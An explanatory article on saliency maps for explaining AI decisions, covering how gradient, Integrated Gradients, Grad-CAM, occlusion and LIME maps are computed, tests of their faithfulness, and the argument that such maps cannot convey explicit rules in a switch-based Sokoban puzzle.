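# Saliency maps as explanations, and their limits in tasks that mix implicit and explicit knowledge

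## Implicit knowledge, explicit knowledge and two kinds of explanation

A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each part of an input affected the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. When a program labels a photograph "dog", the map might colour the muzzle and ears brightly and leave the lawn dark. Developers and users look at the maps to find out why a program gave a particular answer. People playing even a small computer game draw both on skills they cannot put into words and on rules they can. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that saliency maps will not scale to complex sequences of decisions that mix these two kinds of knowledge.

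### The switch game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto target squares. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck and make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version common in research, with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that no known method solves every large level quickly. Researchers often use the game to study planning.

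Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a smaller puzzle with an extra rule, which they later used to compare explanations on human players. It has one box, one target and a switch, which is a floor cell. The player has a move action and a push action for each of the four directions. A move works only if the next cell is empty. A push shifts the box by one cell and takes the player into the cell the box left, unless a wall blocks the box. The switch cell starts green. Walking onto it turns the switch on and the cell pink, and walking onto it again turns the switch off.

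The switch works differently in the two versions of the game. In one, the player must turn it on before pushing the box, and pushing with the switch off ends the game at a cost of 100. The switch being on is then a precondition of pushing, which means it must be true before the player can take that action. In the other version, the player can push the box with the switch off, but the push costs 10 instead of 1.

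### What people know and what they can state

Implicit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. For example, a player finds the box at a glance but could not say how. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that a person can state, such as a rule, a condition, a goal or a cause. A player can state the switch rule in one short sentence. Many writers call implicit knowledge "tacit", after Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell".

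Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins with cycling and swimming. A cyclist may be entirely wrong about how she keeps her balance and still cycle without trouble. His other standard example is recognizing faces. We pick out an acquaintance at once, even though any description we give of him fits millions of other people. The British police of the time kept a slide file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but they used even the finished picture only as one clue among others.

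Polanyi explains this by saying that we rely on many small clues while attending to the thing they add up to. A batsman, for example, watches the ball and loses the stroke if he looks at his bat instead. Polanyi cites an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when questioned. Polanyi concedes that such studies cover a narrow range of cases, but they are enough to support the modest claim that people can tell things apart without knowing which clues they are using.

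He also makes the broader claim that all explicit knowledge rests on implicit knowledge. Someone told that the switch must be on still has to recognise the switch and see whether it is on, and at some point they have no further rules for doing that. This seems right, and it means that no task is entirely explicit. The distinction is therefore most useful when applied to what a particular person can state about a particular task.

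In this sense, one task can easily require both kinds of knowledge, as the switch game does. The game is a toy in that its board is so plain that a programmer could write a rule for finding the box, which nobody could do for photographs of a cluttered warehouse. The agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* does not need to recognize objects in an image at all, because it receives the board as a table of symbols.

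Many medical tasks mix explicit and implicit knowledge. A guideline may call for a second scan when a nodule exceeds a certain diameter, and a radiologist can quote it to the patient. But she learned to tell a nodule from a blood vessel by looking at many scans beside someone more experienced. Polanyi similarly says that the lists of symptoms in diagnosis textbooks are useless to a student who has not learned to apply them at the bedside. *Recognizing Tacit Knowledge in Medical Epistemology* (2006) uses this point to criticize evidence-based medicine, the movement to base all medical decisions on certain kinds of quantitative research, arguing that explicit findings depend on implicit knowledge that comes from experience.

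Ahmed and Rikakis (2026), in *A methodology for integrating AI into embodied human intelligence*, give an example from nursing. To judge whether a patient is retaining water, student nurses learn to check the past three days' morning weights, fluid intake and fluid output, and to restrict fluids if weight and intake are high. An experienced nurse also notices lethargy, skin elasticity, the patient's mental state and how the patient responds to her. Her notes record the decision but often leave out some of what went into it.

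Training moves the boundary between implicit and explicit knowledge. A nurse starts from rules she can recite and ends with judgements she would struggle to justify in full. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, describes a martial artist who tries for months to follow an instruction to put his hips into a punch, and then one day finds that he can. Implicit knowledge can also become explicit. Motion studies break a skill into elementary movements, and a trainer can then describe things the athlete had been doing without knowing it. Polanyi accepts that this helps, but adds that nobody acquires a skill by learning its fragments alone.

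Scholars disagree about how fully a skill can be made explicit. According to Lowney, the sociologist Harry Collins thinks that bodily skills could in principle be made fully explicit and that only knowledge rooted in social life could not. Lowney thinks this limit also applies to much more basic knowledge. We don't need to settle the dispute to judge explanations, because a person has to be able to understand an explanation with the vocabulary they have today.

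### Machines that learn from examples

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, sets the values of the first units. Later units combine the values they receive, and the last units give the output. To train a network, engineers run it on many examples and adjust the weights to reduce its errors, usually by backpropagation, which works back from the error at the output to the weights that contributed to it. Nobody sets the final weights by hand, and Lowney notes that programmers have no direct access to the function of the units in the middle.

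A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Many such agents use a neural network to choose. Sreedharan and colleagues trained an agent on the switch game, with a large penalty for pushing the box while the switch was off. They added a small penalty for leaving the switch alone and another that grew with the distance between box and target. An agent can learn from these penalties to visit the switch before it touches the box, without storing any sentence about switches.

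Kambhampati wrote about systems of this sort in *Polanyi's Revenge*, a 2021 essay in Communications of the ACM. He accepts that learning from examples was the right way to get machines to recognise faces and voices, because people cannot state how they do it themselves. But he objects that researchers and firms now use the same method for tasks where people can state the rules. He cites anecdotal evidence that companies convert their operating procedures into training data, from which a network then relearns the procedures. He compares this to a new employee who refuses all advice on procedure and insists on working it out by watching, which he thinks would be wildly inefficient.

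Another of his examples is weaker. He objects to research in which a system learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, even though the puzzle's rules are simple. But a person can know the rules perfectly and still not know how to solve the cube. Explicit knowledge of which moves are allowed is different from knowledge of which move to make next, and an explanation can supply either without the other.

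Kambhampati also argues that if a system has formed its own internal representations from raw data, there is little reason to expect its reasoning to make sense to the people who work with it. He was writing before chat assistants made it common to instruct a machine in plain language, so his remarks about systems that cannot take advice are probably more dated than those about systems that cannot explain themselves.

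### Pointing and symbols

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) starts from how people explain things to each other. In a pointing explanation, one person points to part of something both can see. In a symbolic explanation, one person states the reason in words or other symbols that both understand. A conversation may well mix the two. Pointing requires only a shared view, so it may be the only kind of explanation available to parties who have nothing else in common. Symbols require a shared vocabulary, which somebody has to establish beforehand.

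A saliency map explains by pointing. Suppose a player pushes the box while the switch is off and the game ends. A program could explain this failure by pointing, if it highlighted the switch cell, or symbolically, if it displayed "you can push the box only when the switch is on."

People typically point when a task rests on implicit knowledge, as when a birdwatcher points at a bird's tail, and use words when it rests on explicit knowledge, as when a tax adviser quotes a rule. Pointing is clumsy for explaining a series of decisions. In the book's example, a traveller takes an earlier flight than his companion expected. To explain this by pointing alone, he would have to pick out the relevant parts of everything the two of them had seen, as if from a shared video, and hope that his companion made the connection. He could instead say, "My meeting moved to noon." The listener may still have to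 reconstruct the scene mentally, but people seem to prefer words. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute this preference to compactness and a lighter mental load, though they offer this as a qualitative observation, not a measurement.

They add that people invent words even for largely implicit tasks. In basketball, a pick and roll is a move in which one player blocks a teammate's defender with his body and then turns towards the basket to receive a pass. The phrase stands for a complicated pattern of movement, and players use it to discuss a game that nobody could learn from a written description. This is decent evidence that people want symbols wherever they can get them. But the phrase only works between people who have seen the move, so somebody has to point one out to a newcomer first.

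Pointing also leaves a gap, as Polanyi observed. When a teacher defines a word by pointing at an example, the learner must work out which aspect of the example the teacher means. If he succeeds, he has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. Similarly, a player who sees a saliency map highlight the switch cell must work out what about that cell matters.

Polanyi also observed that a clue looks different once somebody isolates it, because it no longer works as a clue. Highlighting a bright patch on a scan might therefore make it look insignificant even to the radiologist who was relying on it a moment earlier. Polanyi still thought that taking a face or a skill apart deepens a person's understanding of it, if the person puts it back together afterwards.

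### What an explanation may be for

How good an explanation is depends on what someone wants to do with it. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, people ask each other for explanations when behaviour does not match their expectations, even if the behaviour is right, as when a toddler makes the best move on a chessboard. The explanation helps the listener predict better next time. Someone who watches the Sokoban agent walk away from the box towards a green square mainly wants to know whether it will do so again.

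Another use of explanations is catching errors. Kambhampati's Communications of the ACM essay mentions that surgical skin markings next to harmless moles easily misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. A doctor who could see that the ink had influenced the verdict would know to discount the verdict. Pointing might work very well here, since the doctor already knows that ink is not a symptom and only needs to learn where the system's answer came from.

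A person may also want to do the task better with the machine's help. The radiologist who reads a scan next to a program's suggestion benefits if the explanation makes her look again at a spot she had passed over, whether or not she understands the program. Or the person may want to learn the task and then do it alone, like the player whose game has just ended. An account of the agent's inner workings helps him only if he learns about the switch from it.

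Explanations also let people contest a system's decisions and correct its estimate of what they want, which is never quite right. If a bank's program refuses a loan for lack of collateral, an applicant who then provides some can fairly expect the bank to reverse the refusal. This works only if the stated reason was the real one. Sreedharan and colleagues warn against training a system to produce whatever explanations make its users happy, since people can be satisfied with a misleading explanation that tells them what they hoped to hear.

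Much of the research on explaining machine learning has been aimed at engineers who want to fix the system and will accept explanations in the machine's own terms. Observers and collaborators are less likely to accept them, and an explanation that serves one purpose may not help much with another. For example, someone who has watched the agent for a while may correctly predict that it will visit the green square first, but still not know whether they have to do so too.

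## How a saliency map is computed and what its values mean

An attribution method computes the values in a saliency map. It starts from a trained network, an input and one number in the network's output. When the network labels photographs, this number is usually the score of one class, such as "dog", before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Most well-known methods belong to one of four families, and a value of 0.5 means something different in each.

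### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a very simple classifier, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed number and adds up the results. The size of that number tells us how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far more complicated, but for very small changes to one particular image its score behaves roughly like such a sum. The multipliers are then the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, which together make up the gradient. For a colour image the map is

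$$M_{ij}=\max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}}\right|$$

where $S$ is the score, $I_{ijc}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ in colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue), and $M_{ij}$ is the value in the map. A single run of backpropagation gives all the derivatives. It goes back as far as the pixels, and the network's weights stay as they are.

A pixel's value in the map measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in that pixel. If the value is 0.5, changing the pixel's most influential colour channel by 0.01 changes the score by about 0.005. The map does not show whether the score rises or falls, because taking the absolute value removes the sign.

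Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to find objects. In a 2013 competition to draw boxes around the objects in photographs, their entry had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network's training data did not include object locations. To draw the boxes, they first had to extend the bright areas to similarly coloured pixels, because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. A map that highlights only a dog's head may therefore still be correct.

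A more serious problem is that the gradient can be zero even when the input determines the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network whose output rises with its single input $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, and then stays at 1. Changing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x=2$ is zero because the curve is flat there. A network that gives its answer a probability close to 1 may well be on a similar flat stretch.

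### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, compares the input with a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of anything of interest. For photographs they use a black image. The program fades from the baseline to the real image in small steps and computes the gradient at each step. For every pixel it then averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real brightness and its baseline brightness:

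$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline, $F$ is the output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Usually 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the exact result. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the difference of 2 between input and baseline gives 1, the whole change in the output.

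The values always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the photograph and 0 for a black image, the values of all the pixels sum to 0.9. Each value is therefore a share of the difference between the two outputs, and it can be negative. In a network that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina, the edges of lesions received positive values and their interiors received negative ones.

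The method can expose faults in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a network for sorting questions by type used the name "Charles" as evidence of a yes/no question. They also noticed that a chemistry network's atoms received identical values even when their neighbours were quite different, and this led them to a flaw in the network's design.

The result depends on the baseline, however. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores near zero and contains no signal, but a black image and an image of random noise fit this description equally well. The formula also gives a value of exactly zero to any pixel that has the same brightness in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, a perfectly black spot on a patient's skin would get a value of zero, however much the network relied on it.

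The switch game has no obvious blank input, since an all-black board is not a position in the game. An engineer could use the same board with the switch off as the baseline. Only the switch cell would then differ, so the map would attribute the entire change in the agent's output to that cell and none to the box. This would show what difference the switch made, but not whether the agent takes account of the box.

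Some recent work chooses the baseline to suit the comparison. In an example from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a network scores a picture of a dog and a cat 8.14 for basenji, a dog breed, and 7.59 for Siamese cat. The baseline is an altered version of the picture for which the two scores differ by no more than 0.01. The values therefore explain why the network scored basenji higher than Siamese cat, which a black baseline would not isolate.

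Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with a list of properties that any attribution method should have. They claimed that, among methods that follow a path from baseline to input, only theirs treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from four other sets of properties. But such a proof is only as persuasive as the properties it starts from, and none of these properties guarantees that a user will read the map correctly.

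### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly a pattern appears at each place. Filters in the early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in the last layers respond to larger ones such as parts of objects. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds its saliency map from the last convolutional layer, which has a grid of 14 by 14 cells in the networks used in the paper.

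The program first computes how much the class score would change with each cell of each feature map, and averages these gradients over the map. The average is the map's weight, $\alpha_k$. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

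$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is the number of cells in it, and $L$ is the finished map, which the program enlarges to the size of the photograph.

As a small example, suppose the class is "dog" and the layer has only two feature maps of four cells each. Feature map 1 responds to floppy ears and has a weight of 0.5. Feature map 2 responds to tiger stripes and has a weight of −0.2, because stripes lower the score for "dog".

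| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Value in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The left half of the finished map is bright and the right half is dark. The stripes counted against "dog", quite strongly in the bottom right cell, but that cell looks the same as a patch of empty lawn. A zero can also mean that evidence for and against "dog" cancelled out. If a cell had a 2 in the first feature map and a 5 in the second, the sum would be 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and the cell would be dark even though the network had found plenty of evidence on both sides.

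Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative totals because they think the places where they occur probably belong to other objects. Their maps also located objects less accurately when they kept the negative totals. Someone who wants to see the evidence against a class can reverse the sign of the gradients. The weights then become −0.5 and 0.2, and the map's values are 0.2 at the top right, 0.6 at the bottom right and 0 on the left.

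A Grad-CAM value is the net evidence for a class at one location, as far as the last convolutional layer records it. The value has no natural unit. Programs often rescale each map so that its largest value is 1, so the same colour in two maps may represent different amounts of evidence.

The method has still helped researchers find real problems. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from a search engine. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the researchers to count the men and women in the training pictures. They found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Counting alone would have revealed this imbalance without the maps. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82% to 90%.

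### Removing or blurring parts of the input

Occlusion is the most direct method. A program covers one patch of the image, runs the network again and records how far the score falls:

$$V_R=S(I)-S(I_{-R})$$

$I_{-R}$ is the image with region $R$ covered. Covering each patch in turn gives a map, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Each value in the map is the change in the network's output when that patch is covered. This method needs no knowledge of the network's internals, but it needs a separate run of the network for each patch.

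Nothing can be removed from a picture without putting something else in its place. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that a grey square adds a colour and four edges, and might raise a classifier's confidence that the image shows an elephant.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, changes many things at once. The program makes many altered copies of the input, collects the network's output for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. It chooses the numbers $w$ and $b$ that minimise

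$$\sum_k\big(F(z_k)-b-w\cdot z_k\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where the $z_k$ are the altered copies and the last term keeps the multipliers $w$ small. These multipliers are the values in the map. They describe how the output tends to change with each feature across the copies, so they depend on how someone made the copies. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, used 100 copies with a little random noise in every feature, whereas a user with a photograph may prefer to grey out whole regions. Sundararajan and colleagues object that small alterations may never leave a flat stretch of the network's output, in which case LIME misses the cause just as the gradient does.

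Greydanus and colleagues wanted maps for agents that play Atari console games, and they blur the picture instead of covering it. Around each chosen point, the program mixes the current frame $I$ with a blurred copy $A$. The mask $M$ makes the blur strongest at the point and lets it fade with distance:

$$I'=I\odot(1-M)+A\odot M,\qquad V=\tfrac12\big\lVert\pi(I)-\pi(I')\big\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\pi$ is the list of scores the agent gives to its possible actions. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain without adding a new object. The program repeats the calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction and fills in the rest. It makes a second map in the same way from the agent's estimate of its future reward.

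Squaring the difference removes its direction. In the switch game, a high value on the switch cell would show that blurring the cell changes the agent's scores for its actions, but not which action's score rises.

Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to revise their account of a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the maps showed high values on the agent's own paddle and very low values on the ball, so they concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that always worked because this opponent is completely predictable. That may be right, but the agent has a memory and the program blurs only the current frame, so the ball could have affected the agent's choice through earlier frames without showing up on the map.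 Atrey and colleagues later tested similar interpretations by intervening in the games.

### Why two maps of one decision can disagree

Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1,x_2)$. The inputs are 1 and 3, so the output is 1, and the baseline is zero for both inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues use this case to compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values, which economists developed for dividing costs and which underlie SHAP, a popular attribution method. The gradient and occlusion are easy to add to this comparison.

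| Method | What the value measures | $x_1=1$ | $x_2=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of the difference from the baseline, along a straight path | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | Share of the same difference, averaged over the orders in which the inputs can switch from baseline to real value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | Drop in output when the input is set to zero | 1 | 1 |

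All of these answers are correct. A small change to $x_2$ has no effect on the output, and setting $x_2$ to zero makes the output zero. The occlusion values add up to 2, although the output is only 1, because removing either input alone reduces the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring their own result to the Shapley values is "somewhat subjective".

Different kinds of saliency map also disagree on real networks. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 means that the two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. They present this as a success because an older, related method reached only 0.208. But with a correlation of 0.254, someone who switches from one kind of map to the other will still often see different regions highlighted.

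Disagreement between maps may also mean that a method is bad, but looking at the maps isn't enough to tell whether it is. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Researchers have had to test it indirectly because nobody has a correct map to compare with.

### The randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In their first test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, which left it able only to guess on new images. If a map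 of a CT scan looked the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have been explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps look crisp and convincing, but they hardly changed as the weights became random. The maps of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also hardly changed. Yet Selvaraju and colleagues had found that Guided Grad-CAM (0.261) agreed with occlusion slightly better than Grad-CAM did. A method can therefore do relatively well on one test of faithfulness while another test shows that its maps barely depend on the network's weights.

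Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, although the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. If the baseline is black and the gradients are random, the result is a noisy copy of the image. An observer would still see a bird and might conclude that the network had found it.

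Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. The two looked very similar. Most objects have edges, so a picture of edges often highlights the right object, and people who expect an explanation are likely to mistake it for one.

Failing these tests can rule a method out, but passing them doesn't show that its maps are faithful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the weight test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A program that used the network's weights to generate meaningless noise would also pass it. The result also depends on the measure of similarity. By one standard measure of visual similarity, the Grad-CAM maps from the large photograph classifier stayed about as close to the originals as the Guided Backpropagation maps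 did. A network with random weights still has a structure that favours some patterns over others, so a faithful map need not turn into pure noise.

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) explains another test, from Hooker and colleagues, who remove the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images and train a new classifier on what is left. If the map found the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. Retraining addresses the objection that the original network has never seen images with missing pixels, but it raises another objection, that the result now concerns a different network.

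### The impossibility theorem

The randomisation tests check whether a map depends on the network at all. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can use a map to predict how the network would behave if the input changed slightly. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, or a hospital might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

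An example with one input illustrates their main argument. Let the baseline be 0 and the applicant's income be 1. In model A, the output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's income, and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0 to 2 at an income of 0.5 and then falls, reaching 1 at the applicant's income. By completeness, income gets a value of 1 in both models, even though earning more helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B. Nobody can tell from the value which model the bank uses.

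The theorem generalises this. In the worst case over all possible models, the user's rate of correct answers when the model behaves one way and their rate when it behaves the other way add up to at most 1, which is the total they would get by flipping a coin.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the attribution method must be complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the value it would get on its own. Second, the baseline must extend beyond the small changes the user is asking about, which a black image nearly always does. Third, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a different, fairly simple behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough.

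The theorem does not cover occlusion or Grad-CAM, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. All common methods also give the right answer for a linear model. Most importantly, the theorem is about the worst case, so it does not rule out that training favours networks whose values are informative.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They then checked whether the saliency values predicted how a network's output changed when they changed one feature by up to a tenth of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing almost everywhere. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

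The poor result on images comes from experiments in which each feature was a single pixel, and hardly anyone reads a saliency map to learn what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments do not show how badly a map fails for a region the size of a watermark. They are still strong evidence against assuming that a positive value means more of the feature will raise the score.

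Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the network directly, which amounts to a thorough form of occlusion. For a watermark of ten pixels and a network whose output does not change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never report one that doesn't exist.

A later preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), argues that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here refers to the ranking, not to the sum of the values. A proof-checking program has verified the core proof. The result probably matters for images, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

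### Transformers and models that combine images and text

Most of the work described so far used convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches, 196 in a common design, and combine information across the patches at every layer. The numbers that control this mixing are called attention. They can be displayed as a saliency map, and a method called Attention Rollout is based on them. In a 2017 discussion of an older kind of language model, Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that information also reaches the output by routes other than attention.

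*HiLRP* (2026) compares 14 attribution methods on 10 network designs and finds that no earlier method is reliable on all families of vision transformer. Grad-CAM, for example, needs a final layer laid out as a grid, which some designs lack. One popular measure of faithfulness was indistinguishable from noise in every combination of model and method where it was defined. Because *HiLRP* proposes its own method, its comparison may be biased against the others, but the result about the measure casts doubt on all scores, including favourable ones.

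The usual measures of a saliency map are now deletion and insertion. In deletion, a program removes the highest-ranked parts of the image first and tracks how quickly the network loses confidence. In insertion, it adds those parts to a blank image first and tracks how quickly confidence builds. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) includes random maps for comparison. On 2,000 images, the insertion score for its standard transformer was 0.20 higher with real maps than with random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps therefore carry some information about the network. But Sundararajan and colleagues' old objection still applies: a network may lose confidence in an altered picture just because the picture is unlike those it was trained on.

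One method's lead over another can be small and can depend on the measure used. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) scores four methods by the gap in the network's confidence between removing the least important patches first and removing the most important ones first. On ordinary photographs, its own method scores 0.38, the next best 0.37 and Attention Rollout 0.27. But the second-best method is slightly ahead if we measure only how fast confidence falls when the most important patches are removed first. Some maps are also coarser than they appear. *DAVE* (2026) notes that some methods compute one value per patch and then smoothly enlarge the map to the size of the image, so the soft outline around an object may come more from the enlargement than from the network.

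*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to a transformer designed to be easier to interpret. The maps changed considerably once the weights were random, which is the desired result. Another approach is to change the network instead of the attribution method. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains transformers so that the highlighted regions stay much more consistent when a photograph is flipped from left to right, though this slightly reduces accuracy. The gains in locating objects were largest for the attribution method used in training, and carried over only partly to a gradient-based one.

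Saliency maps are more complicated for vision-language models, which write answers to questions about pictures, because an answer consists of many words, each with its own score, and later words depend on earlier ones. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests eight methods on such models and reports the results separately for right and wrong answers. On one set of questions about images, its own method has an insertion score of 0.603 when the model is right and 0.591 when it is wrong. Another method scores slightly higher on wrong answers (0.572) than on right ones (0.560). We should expect faithful maps to score well even on wrong answers, because they reflect what the model relied on, whether or not it should have. A user therefore cannot take a clear and faithful map as a sign that the answer is correct.

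## What a saliency map leaves out when the reason is a rule

When the reason for a decision is a rule, even a perfectly faithful saliency map may not show the reader that reason. Kambhampati and colleagues argue from such tasks that pointing alone is not enough to explain a decision. Their paper appeared in a conference track for speculative research agendas, and the argument takes only a few paragraphs, so readers have to fill in some of the steps.

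### The argument

They use the term "space time signal tube" for raw data that a person and a machine can both perceive. A highlighted region in a photograph is one example, and so is a video clip or the path of a robot's arm through the air. Saliency maps and motion trajectories therefore fall under the same argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person and an AI system that share no symbols can communicate in only two ways. Either the person learns to read the system's internal representations, or the two exchange raw signals.
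2. People should not have to learn the system's internal representations, because designers should arrange the interaction for people's benefit.
3. Complex tasks with many successive decisions often involve explicit knowledge as well as implicit knowledge.
4. Exchanging explicit knowledge through raw signals alone puts an intolerable mental load on people.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that an AI system should be able to give explanations and take advice in symbols its users already understand, however it reasons internally. Their conclusion also depends on symbols greatly reducing cognitive load, a premise they draw from how people talk to each other.

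A saliency map might fail to convey a rule because it doesn't contain the information, or because the information is spread over many maps and piecing it together takes more effort than people can manage. Kambhampati and colleagues mostly argue that the effort is too great. They discuss training an agent by having people compare clips of its behaviour and pick the one they prefer. They accept that this could in theory work for explicit tasks too, but object that it would be extremely cumbersome. However, it is easier to prove that the information is missing, at least from a single map.

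### Three rules with the same map

Suppose a program predicts whether a push will work in the switch game from only two inputs. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the player stands beside the box, and $x_2$ is 1 if the switch is on. Each is 0 otherwise. In the version of the game where the switch must be on, the right prediction is $f=x_1x_2$, which is 1 only if both conditions hold. A badly trained program might instead compute $g=(x_1+x_2)/2$, in which each condition adds 1/2. Another might compute $h=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, which is 1 if at least one condition holds.

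When the player is beside the box and the switch is on, all three programs output 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero averages each gradient along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For $f$, the gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2. For $g$, it is 1/2 along the whole path. For $h$, it is $1-x_2$, which falls from 1 to 0 and also averages 1/2. The averages for $x_2$ are the same.

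| Rule | Output | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient | Occlusion to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed ($f$) | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Each helps ($g$) | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Either is enough ($h$) | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A user who sees only the Integrated Gradients map can't tell which of these rules the program follows, and Shapley values don't help because they are also 1/2 and 1/2 in every row. The plain gradient and occlusion separate the rules, but only if the user sees the numbers. If the plotting software rescales each map so that its largest value is 1, as many tools do, "both are needed" and "each helps" look the same. For "either is enough", the gradient and occlusion maps are blank, although the output depends on both inputs.

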